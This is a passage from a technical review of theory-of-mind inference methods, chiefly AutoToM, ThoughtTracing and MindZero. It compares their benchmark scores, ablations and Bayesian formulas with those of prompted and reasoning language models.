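A system may agree with people only because it makes the same mistakes. LaBToM's results include a case where matching people more closely would have meant reasoning worse. A player who turns out to need a red key looks in box 1 first, which implies that she didn't initially think the key was most likely to be in box 2. LaBToM gave a rating of zero to the claim that she did think so. People rated the claim low at first and then raised their ratings, apparently because they didn't follow the implication through.

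In other cases the people were right. In one example, a player walks confidently past two boxes to a third. LaBToM treats any true belief as knowledge, so it rated "she does not know which box contains a red key" below 0.5. People rated it above 0.5, since she hadn't looked inside yet. The meaning of "know" depends on how people use the word, so they can hardly all be wrong about it. This difference probably explains LaBToM's low score (0.31) for claims about what the player initially knew. GPT-4o scored 0.51 on these claims when its prompt left out the sample ratings. They are the only type of sentence on which a prompted model scored higher than LaBToM.

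The better reply to the objection is that a hybrid has little opportunity to copy people's judgements. NIPE and LIRAS calculate what an efficient planner would do, and they correlate highly with people because people's average judgements come close to that calculation. The objection applies more strongly to LaBToM, because Ying and colleagues chose its thresholds and its $\beta$ to fit the same ratings they scored it on. They therefore also searched within 0.2 of plausible starting values for the thresholds that fitted worst, and the correlation was still 0.71.

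Another test used no ratings. For each of the 469 sentences, it compared the score LaBToM gave the sentence in the scenario the writer had watched with its score in other scenarios that had the same map but different moves. LaBToM scored the original higher 71% of the time for current beliefs and 70% for initial ones. The figures for GPT-4o were 59% and 38%. Ties counted as failures, and some sentences fitted both scenarios equally well.

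Copying is a more serious worry for prompted models, which were trained on enormous amounts of human writing. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that how strongly a score supports an ability depends partly on how probable the alternative strategies were beforehand. The unusual rules are useful because they make an obvious alternative fail. When a key and its door must differ in colour, matching a yellow key to a yellow door gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 used this shortcut in 2023, but o3's correlation of 0.79 on that version of the gem puzzle is hard to explain by imitation.

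When the true goal is known, a study can compare a system's answers with both that goal and human judgments, as the CLIPS experiment did. For beliefs, there is usually no true answer to compare with, because the player in these mazes is a character whose moves the researchers devised. The human average also depends on which raters are included. For NIPE, the researchers excluded six people for disagreeing with the majority on at least five of their seven scenarios. This removes careless answers but also makes people look more unanimous than they are.

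## One automated hybrid on five benchmarks: AutoToM

LIRAS generates its own model of an agent, but only for grid worlds. AutoToM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, does this for situations described in text. Two of its five developers had also worked on BIP-ALM and LIMP, for which researchers chose the mental variables by hand for each benchmark. AutoToM selects these variables automatically for each question, and its developers ran it with the same settings on five benchmarks.

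### Choosing what to model

An agent model is the list of variables that go into the Bayesian calculation. The observable variables are the state of the world and what the person does or says, and the mental variables are what the person sees, believes and wants. If the question is about what one person thinks another thinks, the first person's belief also has to cover the other person's mind.

These choices give 30 possible models for a single timestep, 900 for two, and far too many to try for a story with twenty. AutoToM therefore starts with a very small model and extends it only if the answer is still uncertain:

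1. The backend model, GPT-4o, identifies whom the question is about and which variable the answer options differ on. It lists the states, actions and utterances in the story, and notes anything the question tells the reader to assume, such as "if Mark has been trying to get a salmon". Each action or utterance by the person in question marks a timestep.
2. GPT-4o proposes the few variables the question seems to need, for the last timestep only.
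3. GPT-4o suggests possible values for each mental variable. AutoToM discards any that are very unlikely given the rest of the model. For example, it can drop the hypothesis that someone in a closed room saw what happened outside.
4. AutoToM estimates each probability in the model separately, by giving GPT-4o a statement and asking whether it is likely. It then combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.
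5. If the result isn't certain enough, AutoToM adds the mental variable that helps most and repeats the calculation. When no further variable helps, it brings in the previous timestep.

With all three mental variables and one timestep, the calculation for a belief $b$ is

$$P(b \mid s, a) \;\propto\; \sum_{o,\,g} P(a \mid b, g)\; P(b \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(g)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ what the person sees, $g$ the goal and $b_0$ the earlier belief. Baker and colleagues used the same factors for the food trucks, but a planner supplied their action likelihoods. AutoToM has no planner. GPT-4o estimates $P(a \mid b, g)$ along with everything else, as it does in LIMP.

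The test for "certain enough" is a utility that rewards a confident answer and penalises a large model:

$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer option $i$, and $H$ is the entropy of the answer. $H$ is 0 when one option has all the probability and 0.693 when two options are equally likely. $|M|$ is the number of mental variables in the model, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. AutoToM accepts the answer once $U$ reaches −0.693.

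### A florist and a salmon

In a BigToM story, a florist called Kavya wants to make a beautiful bouquet and sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and nibbles the petals. Kavya then starts arranging the bouquet with those roses. Does she believe they are fresh or damaged?

AutoToM's first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes. The story leaves out whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the two mental variables is 0.04, which gives a utility of −0.733, just below the threshold.

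AutoToM then adds her goal and accounts for her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to make it from roses she knows are damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97. The evidence from her action therefore favours that belief by about 32 to 1. The entropy drops to 0.135 and the cost rises to 0.06, so the utility is −0.195 and AutoToM stops.

The threshold is low. With two answer options and three mental variables, any answer with a probability above about 0.67 passes. The utility measures only confidence, so a model that gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.97 would score the same as one that gave the right answer that probability.

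AutoToM adds timesteps only when necessary, which saves a lot of computation on longer stories. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark has searched the stove and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think it is in the microwave? His behaviour spans 23 timesteps, but the last one is enough, because he would be unlikely to open the microwave if he thought the salmon was somewhere else. From that timestep alone, AutoToM gives the right answer a probability of 0.998.

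AutoToM handles questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the ball is, one level at a time. It infers what Anne believes about the situation, samples one possible state of the world from that belief, and works out what Sally would believe if that state were real. It can repeat this for any number of levels. Because it passes only one possible state down each time, a mistake at one level affects all the levels below it.

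### The scores

Two of the five benchmarks are MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. The other three are text only:

- ToMi has 1,000 questions about Sally–Anne-style stories built from templates, in which people come and go while objects are moved between containers. Most ask where one person thinks an object is, or where one person thinks another will look, while the rest check whether the reader knows where the object is now or was at the start.
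- BigToM has 1,200 questions about short everyday stories like Kavya's. Forward questions ask what a person will believe or do given what they have seen, and backward questions ask what they believe given what they did.
- Hi-ToM nests beliefs up to four deep, as in "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?" To limit the cost, Zhang and colleagues used a subset of 200 questions, 40 at each level from zero (where the object really is) to four.

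On the two benchmarks with video, every method received the same fused text, so differences in perception can't explain the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Flash Thinking is the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are also reasoning models.

| | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM, using GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |
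| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 71.9 | 86.3 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.7 | 82.0 | 48.0 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
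| BIP-ALM | 55.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 | 42.1 |

(The first version of the paper gave AutoToM 75.5% on MMToM-QA. Its other four scores were the same.)

The two older hybrids did worse on average than GPT-4o with no hybrid. BIP-ALM scored 56.2% even on MMToM-QA, the benchmark it was designed for, apparently because the AutoToM researchers ran it with GPT-4o in place of its fine-tuned small model. Both hybrids assume that people in a home are looking for objects. Their variables therefore don't suit a story about a florist, and a Bayesian model with the wrong variables can do worse than a language model alone.

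### Where AutoToM improves on GPT-4o

AutoToM outscores its own backend model by from 4.5 points (on BigToM) to 39 points (on MMToM-QA). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Bayesian inverse planning, which they say is more robust on nested beliefs and on long stories with complex surroundings.

The Hi-ToM results support the second part. The table includes SimToM, a prompting method in which GPT-4o takes the character's perspective before answering.

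| Levels of nesting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 95.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| SimToM, using GPT-4o | 100 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 17.5 |

On Hi-ToM, GPT-4o is almost as good as AutoToM when the question is where the object is, but 40 points behind at the third level. SimToM does about as well as AutoToM overall (71.0% against 72.5%) without any Bayesian calculation, so most of AutoToM's gain on this benchmark seems to come from keeping track of what each character knows, which a good prompt can also do. On MuMA-ToM, where a person may be lying, SimToM scored only 47.6%, well below GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt.

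Text length explains less of AutoToM's advantage than it seems to. The advantage is largest on MMToM-QA, which has by far the longest texts, but GPT-4o answered only 32.3% of that benchmark's goal questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that had merely lost track of a long story would score close to 50%. GPT-4o's errors are more like those of GPT-4 the previous year, which consistently misinterpreted a person opening a container and taking nothing. AutoToM's advantage also doesn't depend on skipping most of the story, since it still scored 76.2% when it had to process every timestep.

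The BigToM results suggest another cause, since all its stories are short. AutoToM and GPT-4o scored about the same on the forward questions, at 92.5% and 92.3%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the backward questions, which ask for a belief to be inferred from an action. AutoToM scored 75.8% on these and GPT-4o scored 62.8%. Like LIMP, AutoToM turns each backward question into forward questions, which GPT-4o answers better. The pattern on MuMA-ToM is similar. AutoToM led GPT-4o by only 3 points on beliefs about the home, but by 20 points on whether someone was helping or hindering and 31 on what one person thought another wanted.

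Gemini 2.0 Pro nearly tied with AutoToM on BigToM because it did better on the forward questions (94.9%) and worse on the backward ones (69.3%). Two thirds of the benchmark's questions are forward, so the total score is a weak measure of inverse planning.

AutoToM's extra steps make it less accurate than GPT-4o on easy questions, because each extraction or estimate can introduce an error and these questions don't benefit from them. On ToMi's reality questions, which are only about where an object is now, GPT-4o answered everything correctly and AutoToM got 93%. On BigToM's forward questions about true beliefs, GPT-4o scored 96.0% and AutoToM 91.3%.

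### Reasoning models close most of the gap

According to the paper's abstract, AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models. On average it does, by 8 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 8.5 over o3-mini. But on four of the five benchmarks, at least one reasoning model matched or beat it. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead on ToMi, Flash Thinking on MuMA-ToM, and both Flash Thinking and o3-mini on Hi-ToM, while o3-mini tied on BigToM. These margins are small enough to be noise (o3-mini's 2.5-point lead on Hi-ToM amounts to five questions).

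MMToM-QA accounts for much of AutoToM's higher average. Without it, AutoToM averages 82.3% and Flash Thinking 79.2%. AutoToM is also more consistent. Each reasoning model did badly on at least one set of questions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 7 of 40 right at the fourth level of Hi-ToM. Consistency helps someone who has to pick one system in advance, although a better reasoning model might also be consistent.

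Gemini 2.0 Flash comes with and without reasoning training, so its two versions give a rough idea of how much that training contributes compared with a hybrid:

| Gain in percentage points | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to AutoToM | 11.3 | 4.5 | 39.0 | 17.9 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking | 11.3 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 27.2 | 21.0 |

Reasoning training and the hybrid raised scores by similar amounts on ToMi and Hi-ToM, and reasoning training raised them more on MuMA-ToM. The starting models differ, so this comparison is approximate. It suggests that by early 2025, reasoning training provided much of the improvement that a hybrid had added to an ordinary model, except on MMToM-QA.

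MMToM-QA remained different because of its goal questions. AutoToM answered 69.3% of them correctly, compared with 40.7% for o3-mini, 36.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 34.7% for Flash Thinking, so all three reasoning models were still below chance. On the belief questions, o3-mini was much closer, scoring 88.7% to AutoToM's 96.7%. The scalable Bayesian planner study also ran o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on MMToM-QA, but found DeepSeek-R1 ahead by 6 points. It gave the models only the benchmark's own text instead of fused text, and it averaged the question types differently. Any single score for these models evidently depends on such details.

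All of AutoToM's question-answering results use the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the backend. The three reasoning models date from January 2025, so AutoToM led on average with an older language model. But Zhang and colleagues give no results for AutoToM with a reasoning model as its backend. That would have been the most useful test, because it would have shown whether the hybrid adds anything to a model that already reasons well.

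### Which parts matter, and what they cost

The researchers removed or held fixed one part of AutoToM at a time. The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks and the average number of tokens and GPT-4o calls per question.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 82.4 | 10,000 | 27 |
| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 81.2 | 15,300 | 44 |
| Never adds variables | 77.5 | 9,300 | 24 |
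| Always uses a POMDP | 72.6 | 13,100 | 30 |
| Uses every timestep | 77.9 | 19,000 | 47 |
| Uses only the last timestep | 69.1 | 6,700 | 16 |

Discarding unlikely hypotheses mainly saves money. The choice of variables affects accuracy much more, but only on benchmarks that the default model doesn't fit. A fixed POMDP, which always includes one person's observations, beliefs and goals, scored 82.7% on MMToM-QA, about the same as the full system. On MuMA-ToM it scored 50.8%, compared with 81.4% for the full system, and did worse than GPT-4o on its own because, like BIP-ALM, it can't represent what one person thinks about another's mind. On ToMi it scored 12 points below the full system. Actions in those stories reveal little about anyone's beliefs and matter only because they change where things are, so a model designed to explain them can go wrong.

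When AutoToM never added variables, its score dropped most on BigToM, to 78.3%, because questions like the one about Kavya stay at 50–50. When it used only the last timestep, its score dropped most on ToMi and Hi-ToM, where the answer depends on who was in the room earlier.

Using every timestep lowered the MMToM-QA score by nearly 7 points. This result is more surprising, because extra evidence wouldn't lower accuracy on average if the likelihoods were accurate. The researchers suggest that irrelevant information distracts the method. Put another way, each of GPT-4o's estimates is slightly wrong, and the errors build up when dozens of estimates are multiplied. AutoToM therefore does better partly by using fewer timesteps. It also uses far fewer tokens, 8,000 per MMToM-QA question instead of 44,500.

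The first version of the paper also tested specifying the variables for each benchmark by hand, which raised average accuracy only from 80.9% to 82.7%. Automating the choice of variables therefore loses little accuracy. Having to make that choice by hand had been the main obstacle to using a hybrid on a new kind of problem.

Even the full system makes 27 language model calls to answer one multiple-choice question, while a prompted model needs only one. The researchers say that anyone with a strict limit on computation would need a more efficient method. The extra computation is a greater problem for an assistant that has to update its inferences after every action, as in the researchers' household test.

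### Comparing its confidence with people's

Zhang and colleagues also compared AutoToM's probabilities with human judgements from two older experiments. They used six scenes from the 2009 maze study by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, and seven from the food-truck study, one for each scene type in that study. AutoToM had to infer the figure's destination in the mazes, and the student's beliefs and food preferences in the truck scenes. The prompted models received the same descriptions and gave probabilities for the mazes and ratings from 1 to 7 for the trucks.

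The researchers conclude that AutoToM's confidence is human-like, but thirteen scenes are weak evidence for a general claim. They left out most of the original food-truck scenes because scenes of the same type differ only slightly, often just in where the student starts, and are hard to tell apart in words. Comparing such similar scenes would be a demanding test of whether a system's probabilities change as people's do.

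AutoToM also got help in both tasks. People wrote the descriptions and made sure they covered everything relevant about the layout, the route and what the student could see. This avoided the faulty descriptions that had kept AutoToM out of the LIRAS comparison. The prompts for AutoToM's action likelihoods also included the assumption that people act roughly rationally. That matches the original studies, but the researchers mention it only for AutoToM, not for the prompted models.

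### How it goes wrong

A BigToM story about a chef, Kofi, has nearly the same plot as the one about Kavya. Kofi adds peanut butter to a groundnut soup, an apprentice swaps it for tomato paste, and Kofi keeps cooking. AutoToM answered that Kofi believes the soup contains tomato paste. In its first step, it had recorded that Kofi saw the tomato paste, which the story doesn't say. It also recorded his goal too vaguely, leaving out that he wanted peanut butter in the soup. With those inputs, even his decision to keep cooking seemed to fit the wrong answer.

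The error is easy to find because AutoToM lists the value it chose for each variable. Zhang and colleagues built a debugging tool that shows users these values. When a user pointed out both mistakes, AutoToM recalculated and gave the right answer. A prompted model's written reasoning can also reveal such a mistake, but AutoToM computes its answer from the listed values, so correcting them changes the answer predictably.

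The researchers report three other kinds of failure. GPT-4o sometimes proposes hypotheses that are irrelevant to the question, especially when it is unclear what counts as, for example, a goal. Its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. AutoToM may also fail to add a variable that the question requires. The stopping rule makes this last failure more likely, because once an incomplete model gives a confident answer, AutoToM accepts it without trying the missing variable.

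## Weighted hypotheses without a planner: ThoughtTracing

A hybrid usually differs from a prompted model in several ways at once. CLIPS, for instance, has a planner, a formal model of how people act, and a list of possible goals that it scores one by one. When it beats a prompted model, the result doesn't reveal which of these made the difference. ThoughtTracing, a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, keeps only the scored list. It maintains several weighted hypotheses about what a character is thinking, in ordinary sentences, without a planner or a formal model of the character. (AutoToM has no planner either, but it still builds a formal model of the person.)

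### Following a character's thoughts

Kim and colleagues based ThoughtTracing on sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a small set of weighted hypotheses to approximate a posterior over too many possibilities to list. After each new observation, the algorithm multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the likelihood of that observation under that hypothesis. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it resamples, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights.

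Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 method for inferring goals works this way too, but there each guess contains a partial plan that a planner computed. In ThoughtTracing, the backend model writes the guesses and estimates the likelihoods:

1. The text becomes a series of steps, each pairing a situation with what the character does in it. Depending on the benchmark, either GPT-4o or a simple rule-based program picks out the actions.
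2. At each step, the backend model infers what the character perceives.
3. It writes four hypotheses about what the character thinks or wants. At later steps it carries each one forward, updating it for what has happened since.
4. It estimates how likely the character's action would be under each hypothesis, and the weights change accordingly.
5. If the weights have become too uneven, the algorithm resamples. If the hypotheses are then too alike in wording, the backend model rewrites them to restore some variety.
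6. The weighted hypotheses are condensed into a summary of the character's thoughts, which the model can use when it answers a question.

ThoughtTracing receives the question only after it finishes the summary, whereas AutoToM starts from the question and builds its model around it. An assistant watching someone in a kitchen is more often in ThoughtTracing's position, since nobody tells it which belief will matter.

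For hypothesis $h^{(i)}$ and action $a_t$, the change in step 4 amounts to

$$w_t^{(i)} \;\propto\; w_{t-1}^{(i)}\; P(a_t \mid h_t^{(i)})$$

The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is a standard measure of how uneven the weights are. With four hypotheses, it is 4 when the weights are equal and 1 when one hypothesis has all the weight. Kim and colleagues set the threshold for resampling at 2.

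### Three guesses about Nora

In this invented example, Nora walks past a wine glass on the counter, opens a fridge containing apples, and closes it without taking anything. The likelihoods are also invented, and the three hypotheses start with equal weights.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of passing the glass and opening the fridge | Weight | Likelihood of closing it empty-handed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
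| Wants the wine glass | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Wants an apple | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Wants a cupcake, unsure where it is | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

After the first action, the apple hypothesis has the most weight, but the cupcake hypothesis is kept and has the most weight after the second action. An observer who kept only the leading guess would be committed to the apple and would have to explain away the second action.

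The effective sample size falls from 2.2 after the first action to 1.7 after the second, so the algorithm resamples. It draws three new guesses in proportion to the weights. Suppose it draws the cupcake twice and the apple once. Each of the three guesses gets a weight of one third, and the backend model might reword the duplicate as "wants something sweet and will try the microwave next". The wine glass is no longer among the guesses, and it can return only if the backend model generates it again.

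ThoughtTracing uses sequential Monte Carlo loosely. The method's mathematical guarantees depend on drawing many random samples, but Kim and colleagues use only four hypotheses, and these aren't random because the backend model always chooses its most probable next word. The weights are best read as a ranking of the hypotheses the model happened to generate.

### Four benchmarks, four backend models

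Kim and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. Three of their four benchmarks are familiar: MMToM-QA, BigToM, and a version of ToMi with its template sentences reworded. The fourth, FANToM, consists of conversations that some people leave and rejoin, and so miss part of what the others say. Its strictest score gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question about the same piece of information.

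For BigToM, 510 people first answered a sample of the questions, and the ThoughtTracing evaluation used only those on which at least 90% agreed. Many of the others had incoherent stories or debatable answers. Average agreement was 94% on forward questions about false beliefs, but on backward questions it was 79% for false beliefs and 68% for true ones. The filter therefore probably removed many of the questions that most need inverse planning. The low agreement on backward questions also casts some doubt on AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o on the unfiltered BigToM, which came almost entirely from those questions.

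ThoughtTracing improved on direct prompting for nearly every combination of model and benchmark, and generally on step-by-step prompting too. On the reworded ToMi, Llama, Gemini and Qwen with ThoughtTracing all outscored GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. The exception to these gains was Qwen on FANToM, where its score stayed near zero. When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen the traced thoughts and also asked it to reason step by step, its score rose to 32.1. The traced thoughts evidently contained useful information that Qwen couldn't apply without some reasoning of its own. On MMToM-QA, all four models scored highest when given the traced thoughts and asked to reason step by step.

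### Longer reasoning, but not better answers

The researchers also ran five reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and a preview of Alibaba's QwQ 32B. They report that models with ThoughtTracing outperformed all five on every benchmark, except for o1 on MMToM-QA. This slightly overstates the results, because Qwen failed on FANToM without the extra step-by-step prompt, and they describe GPT-4o with both techniques as only comparable to o3-mini at medium effort on MMToM-QA.

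ThoughtTracing's advantage was clearer on the reworded ToMi, where GPT-4o scored 76% with it, almost 10 points above o1 and o3-mini at low effort. This score was also higher than o1's at higher effort. ThoughtTracing produced fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, or o1 at medium or high effort. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with both techniques used less than half as many output tokens as o3-mini at medium effort. These counts make ThoughtTracing look somewhat more efficient than it is, because it makes many separate calls to the backend model and output counts exclude the prompt tokens processed in each call.

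Kim and colleagues found that reasoning for longer did not consistently help reasoning models on these benchmarks, although it usually does in mathematics. High effort helped o1 on the reworded ToMi, but its best results on the other three benchmarks came at low effort. More effort helped o3-mini only on MMToM-QA. On the reworded ToMi, DeepSeek-R1 changed its line of thought an average of 9.7 times before a wrong answer and 6.2 times before a right one, but on MMToM-QA the averages were nearly equal (6.8 and 6.5).

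The error rates also differed between true and false beliefs. On the reworded ToMi, o1 and o3-mini were almost perfect when a character had not seen an object being moved. When the character had seen the move, which should be easier, the models' scores fell below 50% and in some cases below 30%, and more reasoning effort lowered them further. Scores that low suggest a bias towards assuming that the character is mistaken, the reverse of GPT-4V's bias on MMToM-QA. DeepSeek-R1 had a milder form of the same bias, while QwQ still did better on true beliefs than on false ones, as ordinary language models did. ThoughtTracing improved accuracy on both kinds of belief for every backend model except GPT-4o.

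Kim and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to social reasoning, but this seems too strong given other results. In the AutoToM study, for example, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the ordinary version on all five benchmarks. Later work is mixed. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), cites a finding that accuracy tends to fall as reasoning grows longer, while the title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps.

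### Is it the planner or the alternatives?

ThoughtTracing's gains show that a method without a planner can improve on a prompted model. The gains might come from weighing alternatives, but they might also come from having the backend model work out what the character perceives. Kim and colleagues removed each part in turn, and the table gives the resulting change in score, in points.

| Part removed | Backend model | Reworded ToMi | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
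|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring perception | GPT-4o | −16.2 | −17.0 | −7.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −12.8 | −9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −19.5 | −20.8 | −2.0 |
| Weighting | GPT-4o | −4.2 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.8 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |

On the reworded ToMi and FANToM, most of the benefit comes from inferring perception. Those benchmarks mainly test who saw or heard what, and a prompt can ask about that directly. PercepToM, a prompting method that Zhang and colleagues describe in the AutoToM paper, focuses only on this step. The weights contribute a few points and matter relatively more on MMToM-QA, where the observer must explain a person's actions. Even there, removing them lowers the score by more than 4 points only for Gemini.

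The version without weights still has four hypotheses, but treats them as equally good. Kim and colleagues used four throughout, so we can't tell from their results how the method would do with only one. They also tried letting the backend model correct its previous hypothesis before carrying it forward, which lowered the score in eight of nine cases.

Other studies support the idea that scoring alternatives is useful. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes a game-playing agent that uses a language model to propose hypotheses about the other players and reinforces those that predict their behaviour correctly. Ablations showed that evaluating and refining the hypotheses was important in complex games. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues) breaks a problem into a sequence of belief updates and scores each one with a separate model trained on examples from a logic simulator.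 Neither method needs a planner to calculate what a rational person would do.

The restaurant experiment by Gelpí and colleagues is the closest thing to a clean test because every method received the same hypotheses. GPT-4o did poorly with step-by-step prompting even though the prompt listed the hypotheses, and it came close to the exact Bayesian model only when it had to consider each one separately. In a setting that simple, a language model's guesses about what someone would do are apparently almost as good as calculated probabilities.

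They are less reliable when the right interpretation depends on what an efficient person would have done. Kim and colleagues found a recurring error in ThoughtTracing's results on MMToM-QA. If a person keeps passing an object while searching, the backend models tend to propose that the person is looking for that object. A planner would give that hypothesis a very low likelihood, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up. The researchers suspected that the perception step caused this error by drawing attention to whatever the person saw. But removing that step didn't raise any model's MMToM-QA score, so the error probably comes from the hypotheses or their likelihoods.

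LaBToM provides stronger evidence that planning matters. The simplified version, whose player just moves towards her gem, kept the hypotheses and the Bayesian arithmetic but matched people's judgements of her initial beliefs far less well. Weighted hypotheses were of little use there without good predictions of how she would act under each one. A language model that plans well could perhaps make those predictions, since the simplified version used a crude rule rather than a language model's estimates.

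An experiment to separate the two explanations would need a setting where a planner can run, such as Doors, Keys & Gems, and would need to keep the same backend model and pool of hypotheses throughout. One comparison would take the action likelihoods from the backend model instead of the planner and change nothing else. If accuracy held up, the planner would be dispensable in that setting. Another comparison would change only the number of hypotheses the system carries forward, from several to one. Repeating both with a reasoning model as the backend would show whether such a model weighs alternatives well enough on its own. The 2026 MindZero study, which includes ThoughtTracing as a baseline, covers part of this with an ablation of multiple hypotheses.

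## Helping in real time against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3: MindZero

In most of the tests so far, the system sees a finished stretch of behaviour and only has to choose among a few options or rate them. A system that helps someone in real time has to repeat the inference after every step the person takes, come up with the possible goals itself, and act before it is sure.

It also matters when a helper decides what someone is doing. Suppose someone picks up a plate, perhaps to set the table or to load the dishwasher. If the helper waits until the plate reaches the table, it has less left to help with, but if it decides too early on the dishwasher, it may put the forks in there and someone will have to take them out.

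Researchers measure the result as speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{helped}}} - 1$$

If a person needs 60 steps to finish a task alone and 50 with a helper, the speedup is 20%. If the helper gets in the way and the task takes 75 steps, the speedup is −20%. $T$ counts steps in the simulator, so computing for a minute before each step doesn't lower a model's speedup.

### AutoToM as a household helper

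The household test is Online Watch-And-Help, which Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *NOPA*. A simulated person in VirtualHome sets a table, fills the fridge, prepares food or loads the dishwasher, and a helper has to infer the person's goal while helping. The helper knows these four categories, but not which objects the person wants, how many of each, or where they should go. In the version Zhang and colleagues used to test AutoToM, filling the fridge means moving two to five items of each of one to three kinds of food, chosen from four, which allows 368 different goals for this chore alone.

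Zhang and colleagues paired each method of inferring goals with the same helping planner, which accounts for uncertainty about the goal when choosing what to do, so differences in speedup come from the inference. They used 20 episodes, five for each kind of chore, and averaged three runs of each episode.

AutoToM, using GPT-4o as its backend model, produced a speedup of 27.7%. GPT-4o alone produced 6.8%, hardly better than the 6.3% from picking goals at random. Random goals were less reliable, though, and slowed the person down in half of the episodes.

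AutoToM used sequential Monte Carlo to carry up to 20 weighted goals from one step to the next. It dropped goals whose weight fell below 10% and had GPT-4o propose new ones. GPT-4o alone also proposed 20 goals at each step, but based them on the current state and action. Part of AutoToM's advantage may therefore come from retaining earlier evidence, which a prompt could also supply. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of inverse planning.

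The researchers left out reasoning models because the models took more than a minute per step. AutoToM also requires a lot of computation. Its developers suggested that a later system might do the Bayesian inference implicitly, and four of them then built such a system.

### Moving the Bayesian calculation into training

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small language models to produce the output of Bayesian inverse planning in a single response. The training is a form of reinforcement learning, and works as follows:

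1. The model reads what the person has done so far and writes several hypotheses about their goal or belief, with probabilities that add up to one.
2. A separate evaluator estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each hypothesis, and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with.
3. A formula combines these estimates with the model's own probabilities to give a reward.
4. The model makes 32 attempts at each situation, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

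Training requires no labels of what the person really wanted, because the reward depends only on the observed behaviour and the model's output. Outside a simulator, such labels are expensive and often unreliable.

For hypotheses $m_1, \dots, m_N$ with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)\big] \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

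The first part is high when the model gives most of its probability to hypotheses that explain the person's actions and were plausible beforehand. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, which is high when the probability is spread over many hypotheses.

The cupboard example shows why the reward needs both parts. After one step towards A, the likelihoods are 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, and the correct posterior for A is 0.88.

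| Model's probability for A | Reward without the entropy term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.82 | −1.12 |
| 0.88 | −1.06 | −0.69 |
| 1.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

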